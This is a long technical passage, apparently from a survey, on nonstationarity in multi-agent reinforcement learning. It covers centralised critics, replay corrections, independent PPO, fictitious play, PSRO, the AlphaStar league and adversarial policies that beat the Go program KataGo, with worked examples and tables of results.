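Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general result of this kind for cooperative tasks. If the critics are accurate, a critic that uses every agent's history and action gives the same expected policy gradient as one that uses only the agent's own. They illustrate it with the Climb Game, in which both agents receive the payoff shown:

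| | Agent 1 plays A | Agent 1 plays B | Agent 1 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 2 plays A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 2 plays B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 2 plays C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

If agent 2 picks each action equally often, agent 1 averages −6.3 with A, −7.7 with B and 3.7 with C. Agent 1 therefore learns to avoid A, although the best outcome requires it. A centralised critic does not help, because its values for A (11, −30 and 0) have the same average. It also makes the updates noisier, because its value for A varies among these three numbers, while a decentralised critic always gives −6.3.

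The centralised critic has the advantage that its estimates stay valid for longer. When agent 2 changes its policy, a decentralised critic has to relearn its estimate of −6.3, but the centralised critic's values of 11, −30 and 0 are still correct. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the choice as a trade-off between bias in the values and variance in the policy updates. The theorem leaves this advantage out because it assumes accurate critics. In experiments on common benchmarks, Lyu and colleagues found no significant difference between types of critic on most tasks.

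They also warn against a critic that uses only the true state when the agents see just part of it. Such a critic averages over all the histories the agents could have in that state, which can bias the policy gradient by an arbitrarily large amount. Adding the agents' histories to the critic's input removes the bias.

According to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), few people still use MADDPG because newer methods often perform better, but centralised critics have become common.

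### Correcting old experience

Deep Q-learning stores past experience in a replay memory and trains on random samples from it. This stabilises training and lets the agent learn from each experience many times. But if the other agents are also learning, much of the memory becomes out of date. *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues, 2017) proposes two corrections.

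One is to multiply each sample's loss by an importance weight:

$$w=\frac{\pi_{-i}^{\text{now}}(a_{-i}|s)}{\pi_{-i}^{\text{then}}(a_{-i}|s)}$$

The weight on each recorded experience is the probability that the co-players would choose the recorded actions now, divided by the probability that they would have chosen them at the time. Suppose the learner pushed the heavy door 100 times while the other robot was pushing nine times in ten, and the door opened 90 times. The other robot now pushes two times in ten. Each success gets a weight of 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.22, and each failure gets 0.8/0.1 = 8. The weighted success rate is 20/(20+80) = 0.2, which matches how often the door would open now.

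However, ten failures now account for 80% of the total weight, so the 100 old attempts are only about as informative as 15 new ones. With several co-players the ratios multiply, so if five had all changed like this robot, the weights would range from about 0.0005 to 33,000. Foerster and colleagues limited the weights to between 0.01 and 2, which reduces the variance but introduces bias. The weights are also only approximate when agents see just part of the state.

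The other correction is to label each experience with its training period. A Q-function would be stationary if it took the co-players' policies as input, but those policies are networks too large to use that way. Foerster and colleagues pointed out that only the policies in the replay memory matter, and that these lie along a single path through training. They therefore added two numbers to the input, the training iteration and the rate of random exploration at that iteration.

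They tested both corrections in the video game StarCraft, where each agent controlled one soldier in a fight of three against three or five against five. Replay without correction still worked better than no replay. For networks without a memory of the episode, the labels greatly improved performance, the weights helped slightly, and using both worked no better than using the labels alone. For networks with such a memory, the gains were smaller, and neither correction helped in the three-against-three fights. Early in training the soldiers moved almost at random, so the events of an episode indicated roughly when in training it took place.

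The labels sort data from one training run, so they don't help an agent respond to a co-player whose behaviour never occurred in that run. Old data is less of a problem for a centralised critic. If the critic's input includes the full state and every agent's actions, the stored rewards and next states remain valid even after the agents' policies change, and the algorithm can recompute the next actions from the current policies, as MADDPG does.

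### Changing policies slowly or in turn

Agents can also keep their estimates accurate by changing their policies more slowly. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019) describes step sizes that keep policies effectively fixed while the agents learn their Q-values. Arslan and Yüksel's algorithm goes further by freezing policies completely for long phases. If a matching-pennies opponent changes policy only once every 1,000 plays, an estimate that recovers within seven plays of each change has the wrong sign less than 1% of the time.

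Even with accurate estimates, agents can keep changing their policies in response to each other. In matching pennies, if both players switch to a best response after each phase, they cycle through the four outcomes forever. Arslan and Yüksel proved that their algorithm converges with probability 1 in weakly acyclic games, where from any deterministic policies, some series of strict best responses leads to a deterministic equilibrium.

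Even in these games, simultaneous best responses can fail. Suppose two robots want to meet at either of two doors but start at different ones. If each always goes to the other's door, they swap places forever. If each instead stays with probability ½, there is a ½ chance at each step that exactly one moves and they meet. The agents may also converge to a poor equilibrium. In the Climb Game, best responses lead from both agents playing C (payoff 5) to both playing B (payoff 7), where neither gains by changing alone. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* notes that such algorithms do not guarantee the team's optimum, and proposes one designed to reach it.

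Bowling and Veloso's "win or learn fast" rule acts on the chase itself. As Bowling and Veloso (2001), in *Rational and Convergent Learning in Stochastic Games*, put it, an agent should learn quickly while losing and slowly while winning. In matching pennies, with $x$ and $y$ again measuring how far each player leans towards heads, the learner is winning when $xy>0$. Suppose the losing player moves twice as fast as the winning one. While both players favour heads, the opponent is losing, so

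$$\frac{dx}{dt}=y,\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=-2x$$

and $2x^2+y^2$ stays constant. A quarter-turn that starts at $x=0$, $y=r$ therefore ends at $x=r/\sqrt2$, $y=0$. The learner then starts losing and speeds up, and the next quarter-turn shrinks the distance by the same factor. After a full lap, the players are four times closer to equilibrium, whereas plain gradient play would have brought them back to where they started. Bowling and Veloso (2002), in *Multiagent learning using a variable learning rate*, proved convergence for a restricted class of repeated matrix games in which everyone uses the rule. For more general games their evidence is experimental.

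Agents with the same goal can also get in each other's way by updating at the same time. Suppose the two drivers at the crossing care about their total reward and are both waiting. If only one goes, the total rises from 0 to 1, but if both go, it falls to −20. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) avoids such conflicts by letting agents update one after another. *Towards Human-Level Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the agents take turns in a random order, and each improves its policy given the updates earlier agents have just made, within a limit on how much the policy may change. In the example, once one driver has decided to go, the other does better by waiting.

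The team's total gain is the sum of the agents' gains, each calculated given the earlier agents' actions. So if no agent's step lowers the team's return, the whole round cannot lower it. This guarantee applies to cooperative tasks.

### Modelling co-players and detecting change

MADDPG's training target requires the co-players' policies, which a learner may not have. Lowe and colleagues therefore let each agent train a model of every co-player by maximizing the probability the model gives to the actions that co-player took. The model describes current behaviour, so it lags when that behaviour changes. A separate approach is to model how co-players learn. Leroy-Stone (2026), in *Dreaming of Others*, proposes a learned simulator with separate parts for the environment and for teammates, but reports no experiments.

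A learner could also try to detect when its experience has become unreliable. In September 2026, *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tested a detector that needs only the team's return in each episode. In the task, a speaker sees the colour of a goal and sends a message to a listener, which has to move to the landmark of that colour. The agents trained with MADDPG for 40,000 episodes, and halfway through, the experimenters changed either the landmarks' colours or which landmark earned the reward.

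The detector averages the last eight returns and tracks how much this average has fluctuated recently. It then compares the latest ten values of this signal with earlier ones and raises an alarm if the two groups barely overlap. The simpler version compares the averaged returns directly. The results below are averages over three runs, with delays measured in episodes.

| | Delay | False alarms before the change | Extra alarms afterwards |
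|---|---|---|---|
| **Full detector, new reward** | 251 | 10.7 | 11.0 |
| **Full detector, new colours** | 262 | 8.3 | 10.3 |
| **Simpler version, new reward** | 104 | 298 | 286 |
| **Simpler version, new colours** | 52 | 300 | 296 |

The simpler version's shorter delays are about what one would expect from alarms at random times, since it raised 300 false alarms in 20,000 episodes, or one about every 67 episodes. The full detector raises a false alarm only about once in 2,000 episodes, so its delay of about 250 suggests that it does respond to the change. But only about one alarm in twenty marked the actual change, so an agent that discarded its experience at every alarm would usually do so needlessly. The detector was also sensitive to its settings. Averaging ten returns instead of eight raised the delay for new colours from 262 to 1,100 episodes.

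Each run in these experiments had a single abrupt change. But co-players that learn usually change gradually throughout training, so a detector that compares recent returns with slightly older ones may find no clear break.

### Does independent learning have to fail?

Given all these problems, one might expect agents that ignore each other's learning to do badly. The strongest evidence against this comes from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard single-agent method that limits how far a policy moves in one update. Let $\lambda$ be an action's new probability divided by its old one, and let $A$ be its advantage, meaning how much better it is than the policy's average. PPO maximises the average of

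$$\min\big(\lambda A,\ \text{clip}(\lambda,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where "clip" cuts $\lambda$ off at the two limits. With $\epsilon=0.2$, raising a good action's probability from 0.5 to 0.6 improves the objective, but raising it any further does not.

In independent PPO, each agent's critic uses only that agent's observations. Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) gives the critic global information. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, found that independent PPO matched or beat leading centralised methods on several hard maps. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, then compared both versions of PPO with QMIX, which combines the agents' individual Q-values into a value for the team. The median win rates on three hard maps, in percent,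 were:

| Map | Independent PPO (2020) | MAPPO (2020) | Independent PPO (2021) | MAPPO (2021) | QMIX (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **corridor** | 80 | 0 | 98 | 100 | 84 |
| **6h vs 8z** | 60 | 9 | 84 | 88 | 9 |
| **3s5z vs 3s6z** | 90 | 80 | 83 | 84 | 83 |

The large gap between the two versions in 2020 had disappeared a year later, so it probably came from implementation details rather than the critics. Global information did matter in Hanabi, a cooperative card game where players see everyone's cards but their own. With two players, both methods scored about 24 out of 25, but with five, MAPPO averaged 23.0 and independent PPO 20.8.

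These results do not show that nonstationarity is harmless. The agents in both studies generally shared one set of network weights, so they were not fully independent. The enemy in the StarCraft tasks is the game's built-in AI, which does not learn, so only teammates' policies change. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that a long battle may break a difficult coordination problem into a series of easier ones. They found that independent PPO can still fail in the way the Climb Game illustrates.

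Clipping seems to be important. Without it, independent PPO did poorly on all six maps where Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested this, and lowering the learning rate instead did not produce the same gains. The drivers show why limiting each update might help. If both raise their probability of going from 0 to $p$ at the same time, their expected total reward is

$$2p(1-p)-20p^2=2p-22p^2$$

which is positive for any $p$ below 1/11. The gain is proportional to the step and the harm from collisions to its square, so small steps are safe even when the drivers move together. With more agents, the number of pairs that can collide grows faster than the number of agents, so each agent's step has to be smaller.

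Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2022), in *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity*, also recommend tighter clipping for larger teams. In their StarCraft experiments, a clipping range of 0.1 worked better than 0.5 or 1.0, which led learning to stall early, especially on maps with many agents. They also derived a lower bound on improvement, equal up to a constant factor to the agents' estimated gains minus a penalty of

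$$\frac{2N\gamma\xi\alpha}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\alpha$ is the agents' total change in policy and $\xi$ is the largest possible advantage. They conclude that sufficiently small updates guarantee improvement. But the estimated gains can be at most $2\xi\alpha$, and with two agents and $\gamma=0.99$ the penalty is 198 times as large, however small the step. The bound therefore cannot guarantee improvement at the discount factors people normally use. In the single-agent theorem that it extends, the penalty is proportional to $\alpha^2$, so small steps can outweigh it.

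*Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports that updating agents in turn beat MADDPG and both versions of PPO on every task it tested. In May 2026, Leroy-Stone still described MAPPO and QMIX as the standard baselines for cooperative tasks, and nonstationarity as a central challenge.

### Why shared goals make learning easier

When agents share a reward, the gains from their small improvements add up to first order, while the improvements interfere with each other only at second order, which smaller steps can control. In matching pennies, one player's gain is the other's loss, so smaller steps only slow the spiral of the players' strategies. Games with mixed motives lie in between, since one agent's improvement may help or harm the others.

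Freezing policies also works better for teams. *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (2023) notes that teams and Markov potential games with finitely many states are weakly acyclic, so best responses can lead to an equilibrium. Matching pennies is not weakly acyclic because it has no deterministic equilibrium. Teammates also have no reason to hide their observations and policies from a centralised critic, whereas competitors usually do outside a simulator.

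Lowe and colleagues describe how agents in competitive settings can also overfit to their current competitors, learning to beat them but failing when they change strategy. To counter this, they gave each agent several policies and picked one at random for each episode, a small-scale version of training against a population.

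## Does training against a population of opponents stop the cycling?

A rock-paper-scissors player who prepares only for the opponent's latest move goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Training against a collection of earlier opponents makes this cycling less rewarding, because a policy that beats the newest opponent may lose to older ones. In two-player zero-sum games, such training can settle on an equilibrium, but usually only a mixture of policies settles, and the individual policies may keep cycling.

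### Responding to the average of past play

In fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, each player chooses the best response in every round to the other's average play so far. Suppose two rock-paper-scissors players both start with rock and keep their current move whenever another is equally good. They then always make the same move as each other, playing rock once, then paper 3 times, scissors 6 times, rock 9 times, paper 12 times, and so on.

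The players never stop cycling, but each run of the same move is only three rounds longer than the last, so a single run is a shrinking share of the history. After 31 rounds, the history contains 10 rocks, 15 papers and 6 scissors. The best response to this average is scissors, which wins 5/31 ≈ 0.16 per round. After 100 runs, or 14,851 rounds, a best response wins about 0.007 per round.

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the average policies converge to equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) states that her proof gives a convergence rate of $T^{-1/(2n-2)}$ over $T$ rounds when each player has $n$ actions. With ten actions each, halving this bound takes about 262,000 ($2^{18}$) times as many rounds.

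Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate is always $1/\sqrt T$. Daskalakis and Pan found a counterexample in 2014, but it needs an adversary who breaks ties in the most harmful way. Lazarsfeld and colleagues proved the $1/\sqrt T$ rate for a family of games that generalise rock-paper-scissors to any number of actions. Their proof allows any tie-breaking rule but requires both players to start from the same strategy. In the example above, the square root arises because a best response's total winnings against the history rise by 1 per run, while the number of rounds grows with the square of the number of runs.

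These results require both players to use fictitious play. An opponent who knows that a player is using it can predict every move and so win every round of matching pennies.

In 1964, Lloyd Shapley showed that even the players' average strategies can fail to converge when the game is not zero-sum. In one version of his game, each player picks 1, 2 or 3. The row player scores by matching the column player's number, and the column player scores by picking the number after the row player's, with 1 following 3.

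| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row 3** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

If both players start with action 1 and keep their current action in a tie, they stay at successive pairs of actions for 1, 2, 4, 7, 12, 19, 29 and 44 rounds. In the long run, each stay lasts about 47% longer than the one before. By the time it ends, each stay therefore makes up about a third of the history, which keeps pulling the averages away from the only equilibrium, where each player plays the three actions with equal probability. The cycling raises the players' combined score, because one player or the other scores in every round, compared with an average of two rounds in three at equilibrium.

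### Fictitious self-play

In fictitious self-play, a reinforcement learning agent trains against policies drawn at random from all earlier ones. Once there are 100 earlier policies, adding another shifts the mixture by less than 1%, so the agent's environment changes slowly.

Storing every past policy takes a lot of memory. Neural fictitious self-play, which Johannes Heinrich and David Silver introduced in 2016, gives each agent two networks instead. One uses Q-learning to learn a best response to the other agents. The other learns to imitate a sample of the moves the agent has made throughout training when playing its best responses, so it approximates the average of those responses. Agents mostly play the average policy, and sometimes the best response to collect new examples for imitation.

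Imitation also weights past policies correctly, by how often each one reaches a given situation. Suppose one past policy enters a room in 90% of episodes and shows heads there, while another enters in 10% and shows tails. If the agent picked one of the two at random for each episode, it would show heads on 90% of its visits to the room. Averaging the two policies' action probabilities in the room would give 50%, but a network trained to imitate recorded moves would learn the correct 90%, because its data contains nine heads for every tail.

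Because all these networks learn at the same time, the best-response network never faces completely fixed opponents. But the average policies change more and more slowly, as long as the imitation memory represents all of training.

### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a more general method called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). It treats complete policies as the moves of a smaller game, and repeats four steps:

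1. Simulate matches between the players' policies and record the average results in a payoff table.
2. Use the table to compute a meta-strategy for each player, which is a probability distribution over that player's policies.
3. For each player, train a new policy against opponents drawn from the other players' meta-strategies.
4. Add the new policies to the population and repeat, simulating only the missing entries of the table.

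The "oracle" is whatever procedure finds the best response in step 3. Step 2 can use different rules to weight the policies. Equal weights on all finished policies give fictitious play. Putting all the weight on the newest finished policy gives the chase from rock to paper to scissors. Putting it all on the policy that the opponent is still training gives independent learning. If the meta-strategies are an equilibrium of the payoff table, the method is double oracle, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in 2003.

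Here is double oracle in rock-paper-scissors, starting from a population that contains only Rock:

| Population | Meta-strategy | Best response | Best response's winnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | Always Rock | Paper | 1 |
| **Rock, Paper** | Always Paper | Scissors | 1 |
| **Rock, Paper, Scissors** | One third each | Any | 0 |

Adding Paper does not make the meta-strategy any harder to exploit. With only Rock and Paper, the equilibrium is to always play Paper, which loses every round to Scissors. Exploitability does not fall to zero until the method adds Scissors. The method then finds the exact equilibrium, which fictitious play only approaches.

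Double oracle always ends at an equilibrium in a finite two-player game. If neither player can gain by deviating from the current meta-strategies, they are an equilibrium by definition. Otherwise the population grows, which can't go on forever because the number of policies is finite. But the population may have to grow until it includes every policy, as it does here, and even a small Markov game can have $10^{30}$ of them. Lanctot and colleagues cite evidence that the equilibria of many games use relatively few strategies, which would make it less likely in practice that the population has to grow that large.

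### The price of a fixed target

Each new policy faces a stationary problem because its opponents' policies and meta-strategies stay fixed while it trains. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026) describes this problem as an induced decision process, which any single-agent method can in principle solve.

However, the learner may need memory, because the opponent draws one policy at the start of each episode and keeps it, without the learner seeing which. Suppose the opponent's meta-strategy in repeated matching pennies gives equal weight to a policy that always shows heads and one that always shows tails. A learner that remembers the first round can win every later round, while one without memory wins only half of them on average.

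The target moves only between training runs, but PSRO needs one run per player in every iteration, and a policy that starts from scratch has to relearn the basics of the game each time. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing methods often take more than 100 iterations in Leduc poker, a simplified game with a six-card deck.

Filling in the payoff table can cost even more. With $N$ players, $M$ policies each and $K$ simulated games per entry, the latest iteration needs

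$$\big(M^N-(M-1)^N\big)K$$

simulations. Liu and colleagues give the example of four players with ten policies each and 1,000 games per entry, which takes about 3.4 million simulations, compared with about 10,000 to train one best response. With two players, the same formula gives only 19,000.

Lanctot and colleagues save time by training a fixed number of levels in parallel. Each policy trains against slightly outdated copies of the other players' policies at its own level and below. This brings back some nonstationarity because the opponents change during training. Policies at the same level can still adapt to each other, though lower-level policies do not respond to higher-level ones.

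### The AlphaStar league

The best-known use of population training is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). Its agents first learned to imitate human games and then trained in a league. DeepMind periodically added a frozen copy of each agent to the league as a new player.

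| Agents | Opponents | When they add a copy | Reset to the imitation policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3 main agents** | 35% current main agents; 50% all frozen players; 15% frozen main exploiters and main players they can no longer beat | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| **3 main exploiters** | Current main agents, or half the time their frozen copies if the exploiter wins less than 20% of games | On beating all main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After every copy |
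| **6 league exploiters** | All frozen players | On beating all players in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% chance after every copy |

Main exploiters look for weaknesses in the current main agents, and league exploiters look for strategies that nobody in the league can beat. Neither has to be good at the game in general, because even an exploiter with one strong trick forces the main agents to learn to counter it.

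The league uses prioritised matchmaking because drawing frozen players with equal probability would waste many games on opponents that an agent already beats almost every time. An agent that beats a certain player with probability $x$ meets that player with a probability proportional to $(1-x)^p$, where a higher $p$ concentrates games on the hardest opponents. With $p=1$, an agent that beats three players with probabilities of 100%, 50% and 10% would meet them in 0%, 36% and 64% of games. Main exploiters and struggling main agents use $x(1-x)$ instead, which favours opponents near their own level. In this example, the shares would be 0%, 74% and 26%.

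Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of this design in a simpler setting, with one map and one of the game's three races. They trained agents using four ways of choosing opponents and rated them against a set of test agents. They also measured each agent's win rate against the past version of itself that it did worst against, averaged over training.

| Opponents | Rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
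|---|---|---|
| **Past players, equal weights** | 1,143 | 69% |
| **Past players, prioritised** | 1,273 | 70% |
| **Current agent only (self-play)** | 1,519 | 46% |
| **Self-play and prioritised past players** | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play alone produced almost as high a rating as the combination, but its agents tended to lose to some earlier version of themselves. Playing against past versions prevented most of this forgetting. In a separate test, adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Under the paper's rating formula, the total gain of 284 points corresponds to winning about 67% of games.

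Human data mattered even more than the league. Without it, the rating was 149. Random exploration is very unlikely to find a complicated new strategy in StarCraft, because a half-learned version usually loses. The imitation policy gave the agents a varied set of strategies to start from, and further training penalised them for moving too far from that policy.

AlphaStar's full league trained for 44 days and produced almost 900 players. The final main agents reached Grandmaster level with all three StarCraft II races and ranked above 99.8% of rated human players, while an agent trained only by imitation ranked above 84%. The main agents played anonymously, so these games did not test whether people could find and exploit a weakness over repeated matches.

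Vinyals and colleagues also computed an equilibrium over all the league's players at each point in training. It gave little weight to old players, which they took as a sign that learning was not cycling. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if a population contains only Rock and a newer policy, Paper, its equilibrium also gives no weight to Rock, even though Scissors always beats Paper. Better evidence is that the main agents did increasingly well against 17 separately trained strategies that the league never played.

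The league was hard to copy because it needed so much compute. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt with five agents, which generated data at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and trained on it at 1/30 of AlphaStar's speed.

### Where the target moves again

A league is less stationary than PSRO because its members train at the same time. In about a third of its games, a main agent plays current main agents, which are also learning. These games can create the same cycles as ordinary self-play, although the frozen players limit how much an agent gains from forgetting old strategies.

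A main exploiter's opponents, the main agents, also change while it trains. The main agents play only frozen copies of the exploiters, so changes in an exploiter affect them after a delay. The exploiter may therefore perfect a trick against a main agent that has already changed.

Even with only frozen opponents, prioritised matchmaking makes the environment depend on the learner's own behaviour. As an agent gets better against one player, it meets that player less often. This is endogenous nonstationarity, but it need not cause cycles. Let $L_B$ be the agent's probability of failing to beat player $B$. Meeting players in proportion to $L_B^p$ and following the gradient of the win rate is, up to a positive factor, the same as gradient descent on

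$$\sum_B L_B^{p+1}$$

As long as the league gains no new players, the agent's loss against it is a fixed function of the agent's policy, so small enough steps reduce the loss and cannot cycle.

An agent that updates in large steps can still cycle. Suppose the frozen players are Rock, Paper and Scissors, $p=2$, and a draw counts as half a win. An agent that always plays rock meets Paper in 80% of games and Rock in 20%. If it switches to the best response, scissors, it will mostly meet Rock and switch to paper. It will then mostly meet Scissors and return to rock.

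Vinyals and colleagues cite a convergence guarantee for fictitious self-play, which applies to the mixture of all past policies. The league weights policies differently, and the agents that played against people were its latest main agents, not a mixture of the whole league.

### Cheaper populations

In 2026, PSRO researchers have tried to make this approach more efficient, for example by sharing data between the players' training runs. In ordinary PSRO, each player collects separate experience for its best response. Bighashdel and colleagues instead have all players play their current meta-strategies once and use the recorded games to compute every player's best response.

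The simplest version worked poorly in Leduc poker because the records contained too little information about moves that the meta-strategies rarely make. In the best version, the players followed their partly trained best responses half the time while collecting data. After 100 iterations, this version came close to PSRO's accuracy with 1 million training episodes instead of 2 million. Adding separate training in every tenth iteration closed the remaining gap and raised the total to about 1.1 million. Bighashdel and colleagues suggest that the recorded games help because they already show where the other players are heading, much like the forecast in optimistic updates.

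They also proved that in two-player zero-sum games, the final meta-strategies are an equilibrium up to an error of $\varepsilon+2R\delta$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the error in the best responses, $R$ is the range of possible payoffs, and $\delta$ is the share of exploratory moves. But the best-performing version used $\delta=0.5$, which makes the bound at least $R$. No player can gain more than $R$ by switching strategy, so any pair of strategies would satisfy the bound at that setting.

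Another way to reduce training is to choose new policies more carefully. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the population of Rock and Paper was as exploitable as Rock alone because the meta-strategy didn't account for moves outside the population. A mixture of one third Rock and two thirds Paper would have lost only 1/3 per round to a best response, the lowest loss any mixture of the two can guarantee. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) call this minimum the population exploitability in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*.

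For any rule that computes meta-strategies from the current payoff table alone, and for any $N$, there is provably a symmetric zero-sum game with $N$ strategies where PSRO either never reaches equilibrium or first has to add every strategy. In some of these games, a rule that uses payoffs from the full game would need only $S+2$ iterations, where $S$ is the number of strategies used in equilibrium.

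Computing all those payoffs is infeasible in a large game, so the proposed method, Global PSRO, uses estimates. It trains several candidate policies against different mixtures of the population and estimates how exploitable the population would be if each candidate joined. It then adds the best candidate, along with the policy it trained to exploit the enlarged population. A single network represents all the candidates, which reduces the computation required.

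In Goofspiel, a bidding game played here with 13 cards, the estimated population exploitability was:

| Method | After 38.4 million steps | After 153.6 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| **Global PSRO** | 0.160 | 0.046 |
| **PSRO with equilibrium meta-strategies** | 0.411 | 0.193 |
| **PSRO with equal weights** | 0.369 | 0.230 |

Global PSRO did better with a quarter of the steps than the other two did with all of them. These results were measured against trained opponents, though, and a stronger opponent might find more to exploit. In Kuhn poker, a much smaller game, ordinary PSRO did about as well as Global PSRO.

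Liu and colleagues removed the separate simulations by recording results while each best response trains and using them to build a rough payoff table. Their method also limits the number of policies, dropping a weak one whenever a new one would exceed the limit. Ordinary PSRO took 1.8 times as long as this method in two-player Goofspiel, 2.6 times as long in Leduc poker and 6.2 times as long in three-player Goofspiel.

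The recorded results are partly out of date because the new policy was still improving when it produced them. They are good enough to identify a weak policy, but computing a final meta-strategy is harder without an accurate table. Dropping policies can also bring back the cycles. If a rock-paper-scissors population could hold only two moves, the best response to its equilibrium would always be the missing third move. A limit of 30 policies worked well in Leduc poker and Goofspiel, but harder games may need a different one.

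### Policies written as code

*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the training run with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, that writes each new policy as a program. The model receives the rules of the game and either the code or a description of the opponents in the current meta-strategy. In some versions, it then revises the program using test results.

They tested the final meta-strategies in 1,000-round rock-paper-scissors matches against 43 programs from past competitions. The scores below are rounds won minus rounds lost per match.

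| Method | Average score | Score against the worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| **Evolutionary search over programs** | +50.5 | −25.2 |
| **Repeated revision, given opponents' code** | +159.8 | −37.7 |
| **One attempt, given descriptions of opponents** | +130.2 | −66.7 |
| **One attempt, given nothing about opponents** | +135.3 | −614.2 |
| **PSRO with neural networks** | −108.9 | −423.2 |

Giving the language model information about the population made little difference to the average score of programs it wrote in one attempt, but greatly reduced their worst loss. This suggests that the model's general knowledge of rock-paper-scissors was not enough to make its programs robust. The worst loss against the 43 fixed opponents is only a lower bound on exploitability, since a best response could win by more.

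A program is also easier to inspect than a neural network. The best one for rock-paper-scissors combined 32 ways of predicting the opponent's next move and gave the most weight to those that had recently worked. Hennes and colleagues leave open whether the method would work in games as large as StarCraft, where it is hard to describe the state and the opponents to a language model.

### What the guarantees require

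The guarantee that PSRO ends at an equilibrium assumes exact best responses. A training run may fail to find an improvement because none exists or because the search missed it. If the population contains Rock and Paper and training never discovers Scissors, PSRO stops at "always Paper" and reports an exploitability of zero, although the true value is 1. PSRO can still stop at an approximate equilibrium if the oracle always comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible payoff, but deep reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that accuracy in a large game. Zhang and colleagues also assume exact best responses in their convergence proofs.

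Zero-sum payoffs matter for different reasons in different methods. In fictitious play, they help make the averages converge, although Lanctot and colleagues note that the averages also converge in potential games, including those where all players share a reward. Double oracle can reach an equilibrium in two-player games that are not zero-sum, but it must solve the payoff table at every iteration. This takes polynomial time in the size of the table for zero-sum games and is PPAD-complete otherwise. Population exploitability is also harder to compute when there are more than two players or the payoffs are not zero-sum, and Zhang and colleagues leave those games to future work.

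The equilibrium may also be a poor one. In the Climb Game, if each agent starts with only C, double oracle moves to B, because B is the best response to C. It stops there and never finds the better outcome, in which both agents play A. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because a player's payoff is the same in every equilibrium. In other games, the starting policies can determine which equilibrium the agents reach and how well they cope with unfamiliar players who have learned a different one.

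## Do the resulting policies hold up against unfamiliar players?

A policy that does well against its training population may still be easy to exploit, and agents that coordinate perfectly with each other may fail with a partner they didn't train with. Let $V(\pi,\sigma)$ be the average return of policy $\pi$ when its co-player uses $\sigma$. Performance against the training population is the average of $V$ over the players in that population. In a two-player zero-sum game, exploitability depends on the lowest $V$ over all opponents. Researchers usually measure coordination with unfamiliar partners by cross-play, which averages $V$ over partners that trained separately.

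In rock-paper-scissors, a policy that always plays paper wins every round against opponents that always play rock and loses every round to one that always plays scissors. Playing each move with equal probability has zero exploitability but only breaks even on average against rock. Two drivers who learned together to keep left never crash into each other, but they crash into anyone who learned to keep right. Exploitability is little use for judging these drivers, because a partner who wants a collision can nearly always cause one.

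### Beating a superhuman Go program

KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go in 2022, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search looks ahead from the current position. The amount of search is measured in "visits" per move.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, froze KataGo and trained adversaries to beat it. Each adversary therefore faced a stationary induced decision process and was trained to find a best response. The adversaries could query KataGo's network to predict its replies but had no access to its weights. They started from random weights and played early versions of KataGo first, then stronger ones as they improved.

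The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After the researchers blocked this strategy, a second adversary learned a better one, which is to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

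The second adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. If the players take each colour equally often, equilibrium play wins half the games, so KataGo's exploitability at this setting was at least 47 percentage points out of a possible 50. Even at 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took 2,223 V100 GPU-days, which Wang and colleagues estimated at 14% of KataGo's own training compute and a later estimate puts at 10%.

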